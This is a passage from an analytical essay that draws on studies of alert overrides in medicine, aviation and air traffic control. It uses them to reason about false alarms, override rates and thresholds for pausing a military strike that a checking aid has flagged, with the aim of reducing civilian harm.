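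The experiments also leave out what people lose by heeding a warning. Holbrook's participants changed their minds about the target and about the missile at nearly the same rate, and they lost nothing by withdrawing, unlike the commanders before Minab. An experiment could add such a loss by scoring teams on how many real targets they hit before a deadline, then giving them a warning that takes ten minutes to check.

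## How often professionals override alerts, and why false alarms matter

Unlike the volunteers in the target experiments, doctors, pilots and air traffic controllers lose something when they heed a warning. A doctor has to find another drug, and a pilot has to leave the planned flight path. These professions have used automated warnings for decades, so there are long records of how people respond to them under real pressure.

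### Prescribing alerts

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, software checks the order against the patient's record and may warn of an allergy, a dangerous combination of drugs or a dose too high for weak kidneys. The doctor can usually override the alert. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of alerts about drug combinations and estimated that clinicians override 79.8 percent of them. The rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 percent.

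Overriding a drug-interaction alert may be the right decision, for example if the patient has taken both drugs together for years without trouble. Researchers therefore ask pharmacists or doctors to read the patients' charts afterwards and judge each override against clinical guidelines. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, gathered 23 studies covering many kinds of prescribing alert. Override rates ranged from 46.2 to 96.2 percent, and the share of overrides that reviewers thought appropriate ranged from 29.4 to 100 percent. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the inappropriate share ranged from 3.2 to over 90 percent.

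Much of the variation depends on what the alert is about. These figures come from a 2014 study of outpatients by Nanji and colleagues, as Poly and colleagues report it:

| Subject of the alert | Share that doctors overrode | Share of overrides that reviewers thought appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |
| Drug combination | 60.2% | 12% |
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |

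Doctors overrode the allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but they inappropriately overrode about 6 of every 100 allergy alerts and about 69 of every 100 kidney alerts. An override rate alone is therefore very weak evidence of whether people are ignoring good warnings.

The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, in which people who see too many irrelevant alerts stop paying attention to any of them. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave a working definition of it. They doubt that fatigue explains the results in the table. Fatigued doctors would presumably dismiss every type of alert at a similar rate, but these doctors dismissed some types more than others and may have underestimated the danger of certain drug combinations. If so, the solution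 would be clearer alerts, and cutting the number of alerts could leave doctors unwarned of real dangers. Ray and colleagues suggest identifying fatigue by a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. A strike cell could also track this if it knew which responses were appropriate.

Inappropriate overrides seem to harm patients. An intensive care study cited by Poly and colleagues found 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. It is less clear whether the alerts improve patients' health overall. Only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review measured clinical outcomes, and another review, *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, describes the effect on patients as unproven.

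Doctors are also reluctant to change a treatment that is already under way. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts. They accepted 40 percent when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and, by subtraction, about 96 percent of the rest. Some of that difference is reasonable, because a patient who has tolerated a drug is probably at less risk. A strike cell that has followed a car for eight hours has no similar reassurance, but it may feel the same reluctance to change course.

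### Collision and terrain warnings

Airliners carry a system called TCAS that issues instructions to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, used a year of radar data from busy European airspace to check whether pilots followed them. They collected 1,176 instructions that lasted at least eight seconds and could score 1,032. By a strict standard, pilots had followed 38 percent of the instructions after eight seconds, and in 34 percent of cases the aircraft was moving in the opposite direction.

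Some of those pilots could not have met the standard. A pilot has five seconds to react, and an aircraft in level flight then needs about 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent, which together exceed the eight seconds. A climbing aircraft needs longer, so the strict method could count pilots as disobeying while they were bringing the nose down. When Michalski and Drozdowski allowed for reaction time and the limits of the aircraft, the share of pilots following the instruction rose to 55 percent, and the share doing the opposite fell to 1 percent. Another 31 percent responded too weakly, and 9 percent did not respond.

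Anyone measuring responses to a checking aid would face the same problem of defining an override. A cell that replays the video after a flag and then fires has overridden the flag by one measure and heeded it by another. An override rate that counts this cell the same as one that just clicked the flag away would be misleading.

Even by the more generous standard, pilots fully followed only about 30 percent of instructions to climb and 34 percent of instructions to descend. They followed more than 60 percent of instructions to level off. These instructions usually come when an aircraft is quickly approaching its assigned altitude and another aircraft is at the next level, so the pilot was about to level off anyway. People may find it easier to obey a warning that fits their plans, and a cell that obeys a flag on a strike has to abandon its plan. But the study did not examine the pilots' reasons.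 Compliance was also low at high altitude, which does not fit well with the popular explanation that pilots at low altitude ignore the system because they can see the other aircraft.

A separate system warns pilots that they are about to fly into the ground. According to IATA's *Performance assessment of pilot response to Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS)* (2019), the first generation, introduced in the 1970s, gave so many false warnings that pilots distrusted it even when the danger was real. Later versions are more reliable but still give false alarms. FlightGlobal reported that the UK's aviation regulator found seven false warnings for every genuine one and was concerned that crews might react more slowly as a result.

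Many of these alarms come from old data. Honeywell, which makes the system, found that 44 percent of one group of terrain alerts occurred because the destination runway was missing from the aircraft's database. Often the airline had not installed the latest version. The software was working as designed, but it warned pilots who were correctly trying to land on a real runway. A checking aid that uses outdated maps and no-strike lists would produce the same kind of false alarm, and crews would probably blame the software.

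### Air traffic controllers and the boy who cried wolf

Air traffic controllers also receive alerts when aircraft are getting too close to each other, and these are often unnecessary. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 percent of these alerts and 91 percent of low-altitude warnings were nuisances at American centres handling en route traffic. In an extreme case from West Africa, described in *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts as false.

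Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, tested whether frequent false alerts lead controllers to ignore true ones. They examined radar tracks for 497 alerts at five American facilities. For each alert, they determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, how long that took, and whether the aircraft came closer together than the rules allow.

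Overall, 47 percent of the alerts were false. Air traffic controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore true alerts or respond to them late more often, as would be expected if false alarms had taught them to disregard the warnings. Those facilities also did not have more aircraft coming too close to each other. Controllers had often dealt with the problem before the alert sounded.

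That last finding probably explains the others. The controllers were already watching the aircraft, so they could check an alert against what they knew instead of having to decide whether to believe it. Five facilities are also too few to rule out a modest effect, and differences between them may have hidden one.

False alarms were more harmful in a laboratory task that gave people less time to look for themselves. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots kept a simulated aircraft steady while watching for traffic. As the alerts produced more false alarms, the students complied with them less, and their flying improved because they paid less attention to the alerts. A strike cell with clear video and time to replay it is like the controllers, while a commander approving hundreds of targets from written records is closer to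 the students.

### Compliance and reliance

Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when a system warns, from reliance, which means trusting that nothing is wrong when it doesn't. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, because people learn that warnings are usually false. When people find a mistake the system missed, they start doing their own checks again, so missed errors mainly reduce reliance.

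Designers of safety systems usually prefer false alarms to misses, since a missed danger can kill someone. A checking aid designed this way will flag many valid strikes, so crews will learn to dismiss its warnings. They will also rarely see it miss a mistaken target, so they will learn to trust it when it gives no warning.

Both habits can exist in one organisation, as they reportedly did at Central Command before the Minab strike.

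### The arithmetic of false alarms

A good aid can produce mostly wrong flags. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 proposed strikes are aimed at misidentified targets. The aid catches 18 of those (90 percent) but also wrongly flags 98 of the 980 valid strikes (10 percent). Of the 116 flags the crews see, about 16 percent are right. That is slightly better than the British terrain warnings, of which one in eight was genuine.

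Suppose crews override four in five flags, whether or not they are correct, which is roughly the override rate for alerts about drug combinations. They would then stop about 4 of the 20 mistaken strikes, so an aid that detects 90 percent of errors in testing would prevent less than 20 percent of them in use.

There are so many false alarms because valid strikes are much more common than mistaken ones. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10 to 2 percent leaves about 20 false flags, so that about 48 percent of all flags are right. If each flag takes half an hour to follow up, the total time falls from 58 hours to 19. But reducing false alarms usually means missing more errors, so the last column of the table assumes that the aid with fewer false alarms catches only 60 percent of them.

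| | Catches 90%, wrongly flags 10% | Catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | Catches 60%, wrongly flags 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 18 | 18 | 12 |
| False alarms | 98 | about 20 | about 20 |
| Share of flags that are right | 16% | 48% | 38% |
| Mistaken strikes stopped if crews heed one flag in five | about 4 | about 4 | about 2 |
| Mistaken strikes stopped if crews heed half | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Mistaken strikes stopped if crews resolve every flag | 18 | 18 | 12 |

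Fewer false alarms save lives only if crews then heed a larger share of the flags. If crews heed one flag in five when an aid raises 116, but half when it raises 32, the more sensitive aid stops 4 mistaken strikes and the aid in the last column stops 6. The more sensitive aid is the better choice for a command with enough analysts to resolve every flag properly.

A crew can also read too much into the absence of a flag. In the first version of the example, 884 strikes receive no flag and only 2 of them are mistaken, so a crew might reasonably treat an unflagged strike as cleared. But suppose half the 20 errors are of a kind the aid cannot detect, such as a bakery that a single informant described as a weapons factory. The aid now catches 9 errors and misses 11. The risk that an unflagged strike is mistaken is then about 1.2 percent, not much below the 2 percent before anyone ran the software.

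Overriding alerts does more harm if people stop checking for themselves. Suppose analysts without any software would have caught 8 of the 20 mistakes, leaving 12. A command then installs the original aid, which catches 18, and the analysts leave the checking to it. Only 2 mistaken strikes go ahead if crews act on every flag, but about 16 go ahead if they override four flags in five, which is more than the 12 without the aid.

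### When a pause is worthwhile

A flag that is right 16 percent of the time can still justify a pause. Whether it does depends on the chance that the target is misidentified (*p*), the harm of delaying a valid strike (*D*), and the harm of carrying out a mistaken one (*H*).

If the crew pauses and checks, it pays *D* whenever the target turns out to be valid, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *D*. If it fires at once, it causes *H* whenever the target is mistaken, so the expected cost is *p* × *H*. Pausing is better when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *D*, which rearranges to:

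*p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*)

The table sets *H* at 100 and varies the cost of delay.

| Situation | *D* | Pause if the chance of error exceeds | Flag right 16% of the time | Flag right 48% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A building that will be there tomorrow | 1 | 1% | Pause | Pause |
| A vehicle that the drone may lose | 30 | 23% | Fire | Pause |
| Attackers firing on troops | 100 | 50% | Fire | Fire |

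For the building, the initial 2 percent chance of error is enough to justify a check even without a flag. If the original aid raises no flag, the risk falls to about 0.2 percent and the crew no longer needs to check. If an aid that can detect only half the kinds of error raises no flag, the risk is still 1.2 percent, and the crew should check.

The formula assumes that a pause always reveals a mistake if there is one. If checking finds only half of the mistakes, a pause prevents half of *H*, and the threshold for the vehicle rises from 23 to about 38 percent. A pause has little value if people only reread the same file.

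"Fire" in the table means only that this calculation gives no reason to wait. The attack may still be unlawful, and the duty to treat anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian applies however low *H* is. The formula is better suited to deciding which strikes need another check than to deciding which doubts a commander may ignore.

Someone also has to choose values for *D* and *H*, which no instrument can measure. *D* includes the military value of the target and the people it might kill if it escapes. Deptula, the retired general who worried about restrictive rules, would give these a large weight. *H* includes the civilians who would die, the enemy's propaganda and the waste of a weapon. The commander hears about a missed target the same day, while the families who would be harmed by a mistaken strike have no part in the decision. A commander left to estimate both values during an operation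 will therefore tend to set *D* too high.

It would be better for senior officials to set the thresholds before a campaign, with separate ones for fixed sites, moving vehicles and troops in danger. Lawyers and civilian-protection staff should have a say. Poly and colleagues similarly recommend that hospitals have a committee of doctors, pharmacists, information technology specialists and quality administrators design their alerts. A published threshold would let outsiders see how a government weighs civilian lives against delay, which is one reason governments may prefer not to publish one.

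### Remedies for ignored alerts

Hospitals have tried many ways to get doctors to take alerts seriously. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) lists ranked alerts, required justifications, and machine learning that filters out unhelpful warnings. It reports that the evidence for each comes from single sites.

**Ranked alerts** are meant to interrupt people only for the most serious dangers. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), a study at one specialist hospital, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9 percent of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2 percent, and reminders stopped about 1 percent. The hospital presumably kept the mandatory level for the clearest errors, so the ranking itself may explain only part of the gap. Reminders stopped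 so few prescriptions that it would be risky to put anything important at that level.

Pilots' behaviour gives less support to ranking alerts by severity. Yasuo Ishihara, a Honeywell engineer, studied terrain alerts recorded over more than 18 million flights and expected pilots to respond faster and more often to "pull up" than to milder warnings. Darby (2012) reports in *À la Mode* that response rates were very similar for most alerts, and that the usual response time was two seconds whatever the alert. This is an imperfect test, because the recordings did not include the weather and pilots did not always have to respond in clear daylight.

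Ranking warnings by severity would achieve little, because almost any misidentification can kill someone. It would be more useful to rank them by how likely they are to be right and how quickly someone can check them. A warning that two sets of coordinates don't match might take only a minute to resolve, so it could always interrupt the crew.

When people must give a reason for overriding an alert, they quickly learn which answers the software accepts, so the requirement may not discourage careless overrides. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 59.6 percent of the time, each time choosing a reason from a list. The most common reasons were "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" and "will discuss with ...". These are promises to act later, and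 Poly and colleagues point out that nobody confirmed whether doctors who promised to monitor their patients did so.

A strike cell cannot override a warning and promise to check later. If it has to give a reason for the override, the form should require the new fact that resolved the warning, such as the time of the video showing that a targeted van never left the camera's view. "Target previously validated" adds no new fact, much like a clinician's "will monitor" in response to a drug alert, and the software could refuse it. Even weak reasons would help investigators afterwards.

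Requiring a second officer to approve overrides might catch careless ones, provided that the approval is hard to avoid. Many hospitals, for example, keep medicines in electronic cabinets that normally open only after a pharmacist has verified the order, with an override for emergencies. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* (2025), a review of research on these cabinets, reports that staff often used the override to skip the pharmacist's check when there was no emergency. Unclear rules, poor training and queues at the cabinet all contributed.

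A pharmacist can also check an order against medical knowledge that the nurse may lack. But a second officer who sees only the strike cell's own file is likely to add little beyond formal approval and some delay. A reviewer who has access to other sources and whose career does not depend on the number of targets struck would be more useful.

Poly and colleagues cite evidence that "hard-stop" alerts, which block an order until the doctor deals with the problem, can reduce inappropriate overrides, but they urge hospitals to use them carefully. A hard stop forces people to respond to false alarms too. With the noisier aid in the example, it would delay 98 valid strikes to catch 18 mistaken ones. By the formula, that is worthwhile if a mistaken strike is at least five and a half times as bad as a delay. That condition is easy to meet when the target is a fixed building but hard to meet under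 fire, so hard stops suit planned strikes best.

All four remedies work better if fewer alerts are false. According to IATA, newer terrain software with satellite positioning produces far fewer unwanted warnings of one common type. Airbus offers one function that reduces the number of collision-avoidance instructions in congested airspace and another that helps crews follow the rest. Better filtering has limits, though. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) examined 24,849 alerts in a system that already screened out the less important drug combinations, and doctors still overrode 60 percent of the alerts. Reviewers sampled overrides by the 62 doctors with the highest override rates and thought about two-thirds were appropriate.

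The missing runways may offer the most practical lesson for a force that wants fewer false alarms. Updating maps, no-strike lists and target records would remove false flags and also reveal real errors, whereas making the aid less sensitive would remove false flags but miss more real errors.

### How strikes differ

A hospital can learn from its overrides because the patient is still there the next day and a pharmacist can read the chart to judge whether the override was justified. Overrides before a strike are harder to review because the strike may kill the best witnesses and destroy the building. If the crew heeds the warning and doesn't strike, it may never find out what the target was.

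This distorts what crews learn about the aid. In the first example, crews override about 93 flags, of which 14 are correct. If only 2 of those 14 mistakes are discovered, crews will see 2 bad outcomes from 93 overrides and conclude that the flags are right about 2 percent of the time, when the true figure is about 16 percent. Each undiscovered mistake looks like another false alarm, so compliance could fall even if the software doesn't get worse.

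Pilots also have a personal reason to obey a terrain warning, because they could die if they ignore a correct one. A drone crew is not in that danger if it strikes the wrong target. But troops under attack may die if the crew hesitates over a false alarm, and few prescribing alerts create that kind of pressure.

Warnings also differ in frequency. FlightGlobal's report put British terrain alerts at about 26 per million flights, so most pilots will rarely get one, while the hypothetical checking aid flags more than one strike in ten. That makes its frequency closer to that of hospital alerts, which have a worse record than terrain alerts. An enemy who understands the aid may also try to trigger it, for example with false emblems, whereas drug-interaction alerts don't face this kind of deliberate deception.

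Commanders could provide some of the missing feedback by having investigators from outside the strike cell identify a random sample of flagged targets, including those the crew did not strike, and tell crews how often the flags had been right. These checks would be slow and sometimes impossible, especially in enemy-held territory. But without them, crews have little to judge the aid by except how often it interrupts them.
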